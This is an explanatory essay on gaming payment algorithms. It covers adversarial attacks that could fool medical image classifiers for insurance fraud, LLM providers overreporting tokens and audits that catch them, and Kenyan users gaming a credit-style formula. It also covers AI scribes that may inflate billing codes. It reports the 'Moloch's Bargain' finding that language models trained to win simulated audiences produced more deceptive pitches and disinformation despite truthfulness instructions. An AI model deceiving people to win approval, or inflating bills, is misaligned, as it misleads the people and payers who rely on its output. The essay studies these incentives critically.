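An insurer that pays for a treatment only after a test confirms the diagnosis could use a classifier to read the test. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Chung and colleagues (2019) built three medical classifiers and tried to fool them. One detected eye damage from diabetes in retinal photographs, one detected a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and one detected melanoma, a skin cancer, in close-up skin photographs. They made each by further training the same standard image model on public medical images, following well-known published systems.

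Finlayson and colleagues then made adversarial examples, which are inputs engineered to make a classifier go wrong. The changes can be too small for a person to see. An attacker knows the classifier's internal workings in a white-box attack but not in a black-box attack. The researchers describe both types of attack as highly successful against all three classifiers. The black-box result is more relevant to billing, because a clinic would rarely have a copy of the insurer's model. Most of the successful medical classifiers of the time came from the same few image models, and an altered image that fools one model can often fool another.

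A simpler way to cheat would be to submit another patient's image. But medical images are often unique to the patient, so an insurer could compare a new image with the patient's earlier ones or search its files for duplicates. An altered image of the right patient keeps that patient's features and passes both checks. Expert review may not help either, because specialists disagree about borderline images, which are also the easiest to push over the threshold.

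Finlayson and colleagues argue that the American system of paying for health care creates a motive to manipulate diagnostic algorithms. Payment often depends on diagnosis codes, and insurers already demand particular tests as proof. The researchers think it "seemingly inevitable" that insurers will also require an algorithm to confirm some diagnoses. Anyone who could secretly influence the algorithm could then redirect billions of dollars, and an insurer would have a reason to make it confirm fewer diagnoses. Drug companies might have a similar motive to manipulate algorithms if regulators approve drugs based on automated image readings. The researchers cite a median revenue of $1.67 billion for a cancer drug four years after approval.

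The claim that people will alter medical images to get paid is a forecast. The researchers attacked classifiers they had built, and nobody submitted an altered image to an insurer or received a payment. They cite an estimate that medical fraud in the United States cost as much as $272 billion in 2011. That is good evidence of a motive to cheat, but it also means that people can steal a great deal without altering images. A doctor can pick a better-paid billing code in seconds, so tampering with images would become attractive mainly if insurers made the easier methods harder.

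Finlayson and colleagues suggest that upcoding in ordinary billing is arguably already an attack on reimbursement algorithms, and that someone could choose codes or words that are each truthful but together bring in an unusually high payment. The padded visit note works this way and requires no technical skill. They also warn that hospitals are slow to fix their software. In 2013, most American hospitals still used disease codes published in 1978, although a revised edition had been available since 1990.

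### Billing by the token

Companies that sell access to language models usually charge a fixed price per token. The provider counts the tokens, and the customer sees only the finished text and the reported count. In *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) point out that the same text can be split into tokens in many ways. A model might produce the word "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider could report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge twice as much. If it reported each letter separately, the customer would pay for eight tokens.

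The extra tokens cost the provider nothing to produce, because the model has already written the text. Competition can strengthen the motive to overreport. If a dishonest provider advertises a price per token 20 per cent below its rival's but reports 25 per cent more tokens, it earns the same amount from each response and also attracts customers who compare advertised prices.

One possible safeguard is to make providers disclose the probability the model gave to each token. Many providers use top-*p* sampling, which chooses each token from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities reach *p*. If a reported split of the output into tokens includes one outside that set, the model could not have produced that split, and the customer has grounds to dispute the bill.

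Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the longest split that passes this test is NP-hard, but a dishonest provider does not need the longest one. The researchers wrote a simple procedure that splits a few tokens and uses the model to check whether the new version is plausible. If it is not, the procedure reports the true tokens. They tested it on responses to 600 prompts from a public website where people compare chatbots. The table gives the results for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model with about 1 billion parameters.

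| Value of *p* | Most the provider could overcharge | Added to a true bill of $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 11.2% | $112 |
| 0.95 | 1.8% | $18 |
| 0.90 | 0.28% | $2.80 |

These figures come from a setting that makes the model's choices more random than usual, which suits creative writing. A lower *p* leaves fewer plausible splits, so the provider has less room to cheat. But the figures all apply to a provider that discloses its probabilities. A provider that discloses nothing has no plausibility test to pass and could overcharge by much more.

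The check also uses electricity. Velasco and colleagues measured about 15.2 joules for each check with this model and 2.6 joules for each generated token. If a token's price is twice its energy cost, or the equivalent of 5.3 joules, the check pays for itself when it adds about three tokens to the average response. For a 250-token response, the overcharges in the table come to 28, 4.5 and 0.7 tokens. Cheating would therefore be profitable at the two higher values of *p*, but at 0.90 it would lose money unless a token's price were roughly eight times its energy cost.

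The researchers played the part of the provider, and they present no evidence that any real company misreports tokens. They answer the objection that a company would fear for its reputation by citing industries that cheated anyway, such as carmakers that falsified emissions data. Their experiment shows that a provider could misreport tokens and how much it could earn by doing so, but it doesn't measure how real providers respond to that incentive.

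### Charging by the character

Velasco and colleagues propose charging by the character, because customers can count characters for themselves. They prove that, if the price of a text is the sum of the prices of its tokens, only per-character pricing removes the incentive to misreport. If two ways of splitting the same text into tokens had different prices, the provider could report the more expensive one, so every split must have the same price. One possible split is into single characters, so the price of the text must equal the total price of its characters.

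To switch from charging per token to charging per character, a provider would multiply its price per token by the average number of tokens per character. This would preserve its average profit margin, but the margin on each response would vary because the cost of generating a response still depends on tokens. Suppose, with invented figures, that each token sells for 1 cent and costs 0.6 cents to generate, and that the average is one token for every four characters. A response of 1,000 characters then brings in $2.50. If the model needs 250 tokens to write it, the provider spends $1.50 and makes $1.00. If the model needs 500 tokens, the provider spends $3.00 and loses 50 cents.

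In tests with the same Llama model, a provider switching from token pricing would have lost money on 7.6 per cent of responses if its original margin was 20 per cent, and on 5.9 per cent if it was 60 per cent. Margins fell for Russian and Chinese, where the models used more tokens per character, and rose slightly for English and Spanish. Users of Russian and Chinese would therefore pay less after the switch. Providers would also have a new reason to build models that fit more text into each token.

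Velasco and colleagues acknowledge that charging by the character does not stop a provider from making its model wordier. Some models also generate hidden reasoning before they answer, and a customer who is charged for this reasoning cannot count its characters or its tokens.

### An audit that adds up the evidence

An auditor can test a provider without changing how it charges. Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, describe an auditor who sends prompts to the provider and has access to the model's token probabilities. For each response, the auditor estimates how many tokens the model would use, on average, to write exactly that text. Write *E* for the reported number of tokens minus this estimate. The auditor starts with a score of 1 and updates it after every response:

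new score = old score × (1 + λ*E*)

Here λ sets how much weight each response gets. An honest provider will sometimes report more tokens than the estimate and sometimes fewer, but *E* averages zero, so the score has no tendency to rise. If the provider adds tokens, the score tends to grow exponentially. The auditor accuses the provider once the score passes 20. If λ is small enough to keep the score from going negative, an honest provider's score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however long the audit lasts. The auditor can therefore check the score after every response and stop once it passes 20. With an ordinary significance test, repeated checks would raise the risk of a false accusation.

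The researchers used a λ of 0.07 for the small Llama model. Without random variation, the score of a provider that adds one token to every response is multiplied by 1.07 with each response and passes 20 after 45 responses. With two added tokens per response, this takes 23 responses, and with three it takes 16. In the experiments, where the responses did vary, the audit caught every dishonest provider after fewer than about 70 responses. The number of responses needed to catch a provider that reported only plausible splits was less predictable.

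The researchers also audited honest providers 150 times for each of three models, with up to 100 responses in each audit, and made no false accusations. This result is consistent with a false-accusation rate of up to about 2 per cent for each model, which is below the 5 per cent limit.

As in the overcharging study, the researchers simulated every provider, honest or dishonest. The main practical obstacle is access to the model's probabilities. Anyone can obtain them if the model's parameters are public, but the owner of a private model would have to cooperate or be compelled to. Velasco and colleagues point to a provision in the European Union's AI Act that lets authorities see the source code of high-risk systems in some circumstances. A provider might also stop cheating when it expects an audit, so customers could save the token counts from their past bills for the auditor to test.

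### Paying people to look rich

In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight paid members of the public according to an algorithm's decisions and observed how they responded, whereas in the experiments on images and tokens the researchers did the cheating themselves. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in and around Nairobi. Each installed an app that recorded how they used their phone, including when they called and texted but not what they said. The app imitated the lending apps common in Kenya, which use such records to decide who gets a loan. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid rewards instead.

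The researchers first observed how people normally used their phones, in weeks when behaviour earned nothing. In other weeks, they chose one behaviour at random for each person and paid for changes in it, for example 3 Kenyan shillings (about 3 US cents) for each text sent. Each cent offered per text led people to send about 25 more texts a week. People changed their calling habits much less, which is unsurprising because calls cost more than texts. The researchers used these responses to estimate how hard each behaviour was to fake.

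The researchers then offered up to 1,000 shillings a week to people whom the app classified as, for example, high earners. For each target, they compared two formulas, each based on up to three behaviours. The ordinary formula used the behaviours and weights that best predicted the target in the weeks without rewards. The other allowed for manipulation by using the weights expected to work best after people had responded to them.

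High earners tended to send fewer texts, so the ordinary formula for income deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent. The Kenyan model has the same form as Hennessy and Goodhart's, so the predicted drop in texts is this penalty divided by the estimated cost of faking texts, 0.035, or about 11 texts. The formula that allowed for manipulation cut the penalty to 0.107 cents, which reduces the predicted drop to about 3 texts. This formula left the weight on outgoing calls almost unchanged because calls were harder to fake.

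The researchers told some participants only the target and the reward. Others saw the formula and had a calculator that showed what each change in behaviour would earn. The table gives the typical error in the payments (the root mean squared error, which counts large mistakes more heavily), averaged over three targets: income, intelligence and overall phone activity.

| Condition | Ordinary formula | Formula that allowed for manipulation |
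|---|---|---|
| No reward for behaviour | $3.70 | $3.75 |
| Reward, formula secret | $4.00 | $3.80 |
| Reward, formula revealed | $4.93 | $4.31 |

Revealing the ordinary formula to participants raised its error by 23 per cent, from $4.00 to $4.93. The formula that allowed for manipulation had an error of $4.31 when revealed, which was 13 per cent lower. Björkegren and colleagues estimate that making the rules public raises error by about 8 per cent, comparing this $4.31 with the ordinary formula's $4.00 when secret. But the formula that allowed for manipulation had an error of $3.80 when secret, so revealing it raised its own error by 13 per cent.

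The results for income alone are less convincing. People who saw the formula made about 12 more calls and sent about 16 fewer texts than in weeks without a reward, but neither estimate was precise enough to rule out no change. People who knew only the target tended to move in the wrong direction, making fewer calls and sending more texts. At the ordinary formula's prices, the average changes among people who saw a formula were worth about 13 cents, but revealing the formula raised its error by 63 cents. The gap may exist because a few people changed their behaviour far more than the average, or because the groups differed by chance. Chance differences seem likely, because the same formula's error was 31 cents lower with a secret reward than with no reward. The groups who saw the income formulas supplied only 91 and 74 weeks of data.

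The formulas predicted income poorly even before anyone gamed them. The version with three behaviours explained about 2 per cent of the variation in income, so the experiment shows more about how people respond to a formula than about how a good formula fails. The experiment also made gaming easy. The researchers had used focus groups to find the best ways to change each behaviour, and they discussed such methods with every participant at enrolment. They openly offered people rewards for acting like someone else. A real borrower might learn the rules only by rumour, and would have to repay the loan.

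People differed widely in their ability to game the formula. Someone at the 90th percentile found it 2.5 times as easy as someone at the 10th, so the researchers could not correct the payments simply by subtracting a constant. Paying people to reveal their costs is expensive, so the researchers asked 177 people, including academics and online workers, to predict the responses. The costs implied by their predictions were too low but correlated with the measured ones at 0.75, so expert guesses could be a useful substitute.

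Many companies retrain a formula after people learn to exploit it. Björkegren and colleagues tested this in a simulation designed to show how badly the usual methods can fail. The ordinary formula's average squared error was 0.27 when people behaved honestly and 3,961 after they responded to it. One round of retraining reduced this to 626, and it took about a thousand rounds to reach 1.96. The formula that allowed for manipulation had an error of 1.94 from the start, because the simulation supplied the true costs of manipulation. When the company retrained on only the latest data, the formula never stopped swinging back and forth.

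### Models that sell to a simulated audience

A person in the Kenyan study had to decide whether to make an extra call, but a language model trained on whatever sells doesn't have to make such a decision. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested this kind of training with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. They had instructions to remain truthful.

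The model wrote two pitches for each product. The language model GPT-4o-mini then played 20 shoppers with different personalities, who each chose the pitch they preferred. El and Zou trained the model to imitate the pitch that most shoppers chose. In a second version of the training, they also taught it to predict the reasons the shoppers gave. They used the same method for the simulated voters and social media users. They tested the models on 1,024 new items for each task.

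They measured success by how often the simulated audience chose the trained model's message over the untrained version's. A gain of 5 points means that the audience chose the trained model's message 55 per cent of the time. To measure deception, they gave the larger GPT-4o the message and the original description, biography or article, and asked whether the message misrepresented it. They ran each of these checks three times and had people validate GPT-4o's accuracy. The table shows results for the version of the training that included the audience's reasons.

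| Task | Model | Gain in share of choices | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | +0.5 points | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | +5.9 points | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | +3.0 points | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | +4.9 points | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | +7.5 points | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | +2.4 points | 7.8% | 5.5% |

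Deception rose in five of the six cases. The exception was Llama on social media, which gained engagement while its rate of disinformation fell. El and Zou also found more populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and more encouragement of harmful behaviour in the posts for both models.

Some of the increases were very small. Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose from about 9 to 13 in 1,024, which could easily be chance, and its sales hardly rose. The number of its social media posts containing disinformation rose much more clearly, from about 17 to 49. El and Zou report this as a rise of 188.6 per cent, which is correct but obscures how rare such posts remained. Their abstract also pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different versions of the training. The run with the 6.3-point gain had a 5.7 per cent rise in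 deception.

The false details were often minor. After training, one model described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. Another gave a death toll of 80 where the article had reported at least 78. The audience saw only the two messages, not the source, so an invented detail could win votes without losing any for being false. A real shopper can return the case or leave a bad review, which gives a seller some reason to stay accurate. Sellers also face laws against deceptive marketing, but the simulation had no such penalty.

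El and Zou checked the simulated sales against real people, using pitches from the Llama model. In 925 comparisons, people preferred the trained model's pitch 56.2 per cent of the time, which is very unlikely to be chance. The participants said which pitch would make them more likely to buy, but they did not have to spend any money. The check also did not measure whether the false claims had persuaded them. GPT-4o detected no misrepresentation in most of the pitches, so better writing may explain most of the gain. El and Zou could test this by discarding every misleading pitch before training and measuring how much of the increase in sales remained.

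## Claims data: billing codes after hospitals adopted AI documentation

In American health care, the code on a bill determines how much an insurer pays. Insurers keep records of millions of these bills, known as claims data, and researchers have used them to study whether billing changed after hospitals adopted software that writes notes or suggests codes. Hospitals clearly billed higher-paying codes after adopting the software, but it is harder to find out why, because a claim contains no independent record of how ill the patient was.

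### From a conversation to a payment

An AI scribe records a doctor's conversation with a patient and drafts a note for the doctor to check. A medical coder then uses the note and the rest of the patient's record to choose standard codes for the diagnoses and services, and these codes go to the insurer on a claim. According to *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the US Government Accountability Office, software that suggests codes to human coders is in wide use, and newer products may assign codes without a human coder. Software can therefore affect a bill through both the contents of the note and the choice of codes.

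How extra detail in a medical note affects payment depends on the kind of bill. For an office visit, the doctor bills a level, up to level 5, based on how complex the medical decisions were or how long the visit took. For a hospital stay, the insurer usually pays a single amount set by the patient's diagnosis-related group (DRG), and a secondary diagnosis that counts as a complication can move the stay into a higher-paying group. In Medicare Advantage, where private insurers cover people on Medicare, the government pays an insurer more for members with more serious diagnoses on record. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, point out that a fuller note there mainly benefits the insurer, and that doctors gain only if their contracts share the money.

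Hospitals first bought AI scribes to relieve overworked doctors, but many now expect them to bring in revenue. *Everyone agrees AI scribes are increasing health care costs* (Trang, 2026, STAT News) reports that one hospital executive who called scribes "magic" in 2023 now wants "coding uplift" from them. Bobby DuPre, an executive at the Louisiana system FMOL Health, gave Trang three reasons bills rise. Exhausted doctors used to write only enough to justify a level 3 visit. The software now prompts them to add a diagnosis that came up in conversation but is missing from the list. Doctors who spend less time typing also see more patients, which is the only one of the three reasons that necessarily involves more care.

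### Higher codes at six health systems

*Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination*, a study by the health-care data analysis company Trilliant Health, covers six large health systems that had publicly announced their use of AI scribes. The company used claims from all types of insurers to compare outpatient visits in 2018 and 2024. The table shows the share of visits billed at level 4 or 5, which the company counts as high intensity.

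| Health system | Established patients, 2018 | Established patients, 2024 | New patients, 2018 | New patients, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 59.8% | 67.2% | 51.3% | 64.8% |
| B | 40.9% | 52.7% | 42.9% | 57.6% |
| C | 65.3% | 72.9% | 60.5% | 80.0% |
| D | 50.4% | 60.2% | 44.5% | 63.7% |
| E | 56.6% | 64.6% | 47.5% | 67.0% |
| F | 47.8% | 57.7% | 43.7% | 60.2% |

The shares rose by 7 to 12 percentage points for established patients and by 13 to 20 for new ones. But the study has no comparison group and does not account for when each system adopted scribes. Trilliant Health says ambient scribes, which listen throughout a visit, spread rapidly in roughly the two years before it published the study. Much of the six-year change may therefore have happened before most of these doctors had one.

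An earlier analysis by the company offers a rough comparison. In physician offices that the company had not picked for their scribes, the share of visits billed under the level 4 code for established patients rose from 38.5 per cent in 2018 to 45.0 per cent in 2023. The rise for established patients at the six systems was larger than these 6.5 points, but perhaps not by much, since the office figure covers only one level and a period one year shorter.

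The rules for coding visits also changed in 2021. Under the old rules, the level of a visit depended partly on how fully the doctor documented the patient's history and physical examination. It now depends on medical decision-making or total time, so some visits could qualify for a higher level with the same care. The change also abolished the lowest code for new patients. Removing that code cannot explain the shift by itself, because those visits would move to level 2, which the study still counts as low. The share of high-intensity visits by established patients kept rising in every diagnostic category between 2021 and 2024, after the new rules had taken effect, but doctors may have needed several years to learn them.

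Trilliant Health thinks that fuller documentation is the more likely cause. Doctors may have undercoded for years because their notes were incomplete, they coded badly, or they feared prosecution under the False Claims Act. Software that follows the rules would correct those errors. This argument is plausible. The company's other argument, that fraud would require a conspiracy among software vendors or among doctors at unrelated health systems, is weak. Health systems that face the same prices and buy similar products can shift their coding in the same direction without any agreement. The company's chief research officer, Allison Oakes, was less categorical in TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity, reimbursement*. She said that the tools follow the billing rules better than people do and are "potentially pushing the envelope a little bit", depending on how somebody tunes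 them.

### Anaemia diagnoses without many more transfusions

*Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) analysed hospital stays covered by the Blue Cross Blue Shield companies, which insure about one in three Americans. The data run from April 2022 to March 2025, a period in which many hospitals began to use generative AI. At the 10 per cent of hospitals where coding changed most, the share of stays coded as complex rose from 46.8 to 59.8 per cent, compared with a rise from 51.2 to 55.4 per cent at the others.

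Sicker patients would also produce more complex codes. To test this explanation, Wennberg and colleagues looked at diagnoses of anaemia caused by heavy bleeding in women who gave birth in hospital. This diagnosis can move a stay into a better-paid DRG. Doctors often treat the anaemia with a blood transfusion, which appears separately on claims.

Treatment rates are a useful second measure because their errors have different causes. A coder can add a diagnosis in seconds, while a transfusion takes blood and nursing time and leaves its own record. A hospital that wants a higher-paying DRG has a reason to record anaemia but little reason to give a transfusion. If more women were really losing dangerous amounts of blood, the rates of anaemia diagnosis and transfusion should both rise.

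| Hospitals | Anaemia diagnosis, spring 2022 | Anaemia diagnosis, early 2025 | Transfusion, spring 2022 | Transfusion, early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaemia coding grew by more than 30% | 4.0% | 12.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| All others | 7.9% | 8.2% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Wennberg and colleagues describe the transfusion rates as relatively flat. In the first group, the transfusion rate rose by half, but the rate of anaemia diagnosis tripled, so transfusions per 100 diagnoses fell from about 20 to 10. If the added cases had been as severe as the original ones, the transfusion rate would have risen by about 1.7 points instead of 0.4.

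The added cases were therefore milder on average, but not necessarily false. Medical coding specialists at MedLearn's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective* note that hospitals often record anaemia from blood loss, especially after caesarean deliveries, and describe the link to transfusion as an assumption of the study. A woman with milder anaemia may need only iron. The first group also began at half the rate of the other hospitals. About half of its increase brought it level with them, which could be a correction of earlier undercoding. The other half took it well past them, which is harder to explain as a correction.

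The most direct evidence comes from an audit, because it compared the billing codes with patients' charts. One Blue Cross company examined a hospital system where the share of maternity cases coded for anaemia had risen from 2.9 per cent in 2022 to 23.5 per cent in 2024. The insurer, working with an obstetrician, found that fewer than 20 per cent of the cases it audited met the clinical criteria. If those cases were typical of 2024, almost 19 of the 23.5 percentage points had no clinical support, so correcting earlier undercoding can explain only a small part of the rise. But the insurer chose an extreme case, did the audit itself, and didn't report how many charts it reviewed or the result of a similar audit elsewhere.

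None of this establishes that AI wrote the codes. The study does not identify which AI tools the hospitals used, if any, as Digital Health Insights pointed out. Wennberg and colleagues list press releases from vendors and hospitals and note that the timing coincides. Luke Chalker, of the data company that did the analysis, told TechTarget that coding jumped suddenly at particular facilities, with differences that neither public health nor the site of care could explain. A new coding manager or an outside consultant could cause the same jump. The insurers' association's summary, *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing*, mentions one facility whose complexity rating rose 6.7 per cent after it announced a switch to AI, compared with 0.9 per cent at others in its state. That facility may not be typical, since the association chose which example to mention.

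The best-known figures have the least support. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's press release, *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher Health Care Costs*, gives a total of about $2.3 billion in spending that "may be tied to" more aggressive use of AI in coding. About $663 million of this is for hospital stays and at least $1.67 billion is for outpatient care. Becker's Payer Issues' *BCBS study* describes both figures as national projections. Neither appears in the brief by Wennberg and colleagues, which analyses only inpatient stays, although outpatient care makes up 72 per cent of the total. The brief's estimate for the anaemia code is $22 million. The Healthcare Financial Management Association's news service (HFMA, 2026) then reported that, according to the research, AI-enabled coding "drove" the full $2.3 billion.

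Inpatient costs per member rose about 9 per cent between 2023 and 2024. In the brief's broader estimate, Wennberg and colleagues attribute a fifth of that rise, or 1.8 percentage points, to coding without a matching increase in care. To get this figure, they estimated what insurers would have spent if the share of complex stays had remained at its 2022–23 level. As described, this method attributes every increase in complexity to coding, so it would also count patients who really were sicker.

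### The hospitals' reply

The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the insurers' claims unsubstantiated. It argues mainly that hospital patients are sicker because the population is ageing, chronic disease is more common, and simpler cases have moved to outpatient clinics. The association reports that the case-mix index, a standard measure of how sick hospital patients are, rose by about 5 per cent between 2019 and 2024. It adds that changes in coding rules have led doctors to report more specific and more serious diagnoses.

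The association also denies that software decides the bill. It says clinicians determine the level of care and have legal, ethical and contractual duties to code it correctly, and that hospitals audit their coding and have people validate it. It accuses some insurers of cutting payments automatically without reading the medical record, then often reversing the cuts after a costly appeal. It says many of the same insurers describe their members as sicker when their income depends on it. It cites a 2025 report in which Medicare's advisory commission said upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to Medicare Advantage plans. Some operators of these plans have also faced fraud cases over diagnosis codes.

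The argument about simpler cases has some force, because moving a patient who is easy by hospital standards but difficult by the standards of an office visit can raise the average complexity in both places. The case-mix index is weaker evidence, because it averages the payment weights of the DRGs that hospitals bill and so also rises when hospitals inflate their codes. Ageing doesn't explain why anaemia diagnoses tripled among new mothers at some hospitals in three years and hardly changed at others. The charge against insurers may well be fair, but it doesn't show that the hospitals' codes are accurate.

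Both associations have money at stake, since one represents companies that pay these bills and the other represents the hospitals they pay. GAO, which provides information to Congress, has no such interest. It concludes that the tools could raise spending if they capture more diagnoses and services, but that their overall effect is uncertain. It also found few independent studies of the tools' accuracy. GAO says its briefing is not an audit product, and the briefing contains no claims analysis that could show which association is right.

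In private, the two sides seem to disagree less. In January 2026 the Peterson Health Technology Institute, a non-profit research institute, brought together leaders from insurers, hospitals, technology companies and federal agencies, under a rule that nobody would be quoted by name. Its *Administrative AI* (2026) lists among the meeting's conclusions that providers' use of AI is increasing billing intensity and inflating medical spending. Axios likewise reports that insurers and providers in the group agreed that coding intensity had risen. The hospitals' agreement is more credible because it was awkward for them to admit, but the group agreed only that bills were rising and not that they were wrong.

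### Codes that rose before the scribes

Hospitals were already billing for more severe cases before generative AI scribes came into use. The HHS Office of Inspector General found that the number of Medicare hospital stays billed at the highest severity level grew by almost 20 per cent between the fiscal years 2014 and 2019. Becker's Hospital Review's *More hospitals billing at highest severity level; HHS suggests targeted reviews* reports that the average length of these stays fell, while the length of stays at other levels did not change. Sicker patients would normally stay longer, although better treatment can shorten a stay. According to HFMA (2021), the American Hospital Association objected then too, saying that the inspector general had not allowed for more complex care.

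Crespin et al. (2024), in *Upcoding Linked To Up To Two-Thirds Of Growth In Highest-Intensity Hospital Discharges*, used records from five states for 2011 to 2019, when discharges in the highest-intensity groups rose by 41 per cent. After adjusting for changes in patients, hospitals and length of stay, they estimated that the rise would have been 13 per cent if coding practices had stayed the same. They call the remaining 28 points, about two-thirds of the growth, upcoding, but they use the word for any move to a higher code, including one that describes the patient accurately.

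Hospitals could therefore raise their codes without generative AI. Dai and colleagues mention electronic reminders that prompted doctors to add diagnoses. Because codes were already rising before hospitals bought AI scribes, a study that only compares bills before and after the purchase cannot separate the scribe's effect from the earlier trend. Researchers also need data on doctors who worked without a scribe during the same period.

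### Studies with a comparison group

Two peer-reviewed studies from 2026 have such a group. Both use difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change among doctors without a scribe from the change among doctors who adopted one:

effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (others after − others before)

If a new coding rule affects both groups equally, its effect cancels out. The method assumes that, without scribes, the two groups would have changed by the same amount.

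Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, followed 1,565 physicians at the University of California, San Francisco, 698 of whom adopted a scribe. They measured billing in relative value units (RVUs), the points that Medicare converts into fees. Adopters billed 0.04 more RVUs per visit than expected from the comparison group, worth about $1.30 at Medicare's 2025 rates. According to Trilliant Health, neighbouring codes differ in price by $10 to $40. At $40, the increase is equivalent to moving about 1 visit in 30 up a level, a far smaller shift than those at the six health systems.

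Adopters also saw 0.80 more patients a week, so part of their weekly gain of 1.81 RVUs came from additional visits. Insurers did not deny a larger share of adopters' claims, which is mildly reassuring. But an insurer can pay a claim without checking whether the code was right, and the data end in April 2025, before some insurers tightened their rules.

Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues studied 8,581 clinicians at five academic centres, including one in San Francisco, in *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (April 2026). The 1,809 clinicians who adopted AI documentation spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation per eight hours of scheduled care and saw 0.49 more patients a week. Their estimated revenue from visits rose by $167 a month per clinician, or about $79 for each extra visit, so the additional patients might account for most of the increase without any change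 in coding.

The gains in both studies are smaller than those vendors and their customers report. The table converts monthly figures to annual ones to make them easier to compare.

| Source of the figure | Comparison group | Extra revenue per clinician per year |
|---|---|---|
| Suki, a scribe vendor, on what its tools can achieve | None reported | $20,256 |
| Ambience, a scribe vendor | None reported | $13,000 |
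| FMOL Health, using Suki | None reported | $10,344 |
| Holmgren and colleagues | Physicians without a scribe | $3,044 |
| Rotenstein and colleagues | Clinicians without a scribe | $2,008 |

The academic studies use Medicare prices, and private insurers often pay more, so price differences may explain part of the gap. Vendors also have a reason to publicise their best results. The academic averages include clinicians who had access to a scribe but rarely used it, which could lower those averages.

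Researchers did not assign the scribes at random in either study. Physicians in San Francisco chose when to use one, and clinicians at four of the five centres opted in. Doctors might adopt a scribe because they are trying to see more patients or document them better. The two groups had followed similar trends before adoption, which makes this less of a concern but does not rule it out.

A randomised trial would be better, and at least one suitable trial exists. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, that randomly assigned 238 physicians to one of two scribes or to their usual methods. One scribe cut the time spent on notes by 9.5 per cent, while the other had no clear effect. These results don't cover billing codes, but researchers could fairly compare billing across the same groups. Doctors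 used the scribes in only about a third of visits, which would shrink any difference.

### Undercoding corrected, or upcoding?

Even a perfect trial of billing would show only whether scribes raise the codes. Holmgren and colleagues say that further work must establish whether the extra RVUs reflect more services or accurate coding rather than upcoding. In the notation of the clinic example, claims contain the score *M* but not the true difficulty *G*. If a clinic used to bill 45 visits in 100 as complex and now bills 57, its claims look the same whether 57 really were complex and the scribe corrected an old error, or only 45 were and the scribe created a new one.

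A scribe can also do both. Suppose that 50 patients in 100 have a condition that raises the bill. Their doctors miss it in 10 of them and wrongly record it in 10 others, so the clinic bills for 50 and the total is right. Then it buys software that searches conversations for missing diagnoses and finds all 10. The share of correct records rises from 80 to 90 per cent, but the clinic now bills for 60. Every prompt was accurate, and the insurer overpays because nobody paid for a tool that looks for diagnoses to remove. (The figures are invented, and a product that also flagged unsupported diagnoses would avoid the problem.)

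Trilliant Health argues that anyone who doubts the codes can check them, since scribes create a digital record of each visit. But GAO warns that some tools may not store recordings and transcripts, which would leave an auditor with only the note the software drafted. Even a recording would not settle every case, because doctors can disagree about how complex a decision was.

People also disagree about what should follow if the new codes are accurate. Hospitals see higher payment for a properly documented visit as money they should have received all along. Daniel Polsky, one of the economists behind the policy brief, told Trang that if the underlying care has not changed, insurers have a duty to the people they cover to lower their rates. Both positions are coherent. An insurer that set its fees while doctors were leaving a lot of work out of their documentation may already have allowed for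 the omissions. Full documentation at the old fees would then raise total spending, even though each code was correct.

### Insurers respond with a rule of their own

Insurers have already begun lowering the billing level of some claims, which they call downcoding. Dai and colleagues report that in October 2025 Cigna began automatically reducing many level 4 and 5 claims by one level unless the documentation clearly supports the higher code. Aetna Better Health has introduced similar reviews. According to Trang, many insurers now look for outlier bills at the top two levels, and a Cigna spokesperson put the average difference at $50 a visit.

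Downcoding, in which an insurer's program lowers the billing code, is a second automated rule that acts on the same measure. Neither this program nor the AI scribe that helps to raise the code measures how difficult the visit was. Suppose that a clinic sends 100 claims at level 4, of which 80 are correct, and the insurer reduces them all by $50. Of the $5,000 it saves, only $1,000 was overpayment, and the other $4,000 comes from doctors who billed correctly. A rule that picks out unusual bills should do better, but a clinic's bills can also be unusual because it treats difficult cases.

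The clinic can appeal, but it loses money if each appeal takes $60 of staff time to recover $50. If software cuts the cost to $10, the clinic gains by appealing all 80 correct claims, and perhaps some of the others. The insurer then has a reason to automate its replies. At the Peterson Health Technology Institute's workshop, several participants used the term "bot wars" for such exchanges in prior authorisation, where a doctor needs an insurer's approval before treatment.

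Downcoding can also increase the pressure it is meant to relieve. It works like the raised threshold in *Strategic Classification*, where honest doctors had to pad their notes to collect money they had already earned. Doctors who expect to lose a level unless their notes are thorough have a new reason to buy a scribe, while those who expect to lose a level regardless have a reason to bill level 5 for a level 4 visit. Nobody has measured how often either happens, and the institute says the effect of the cuts is not yet known.

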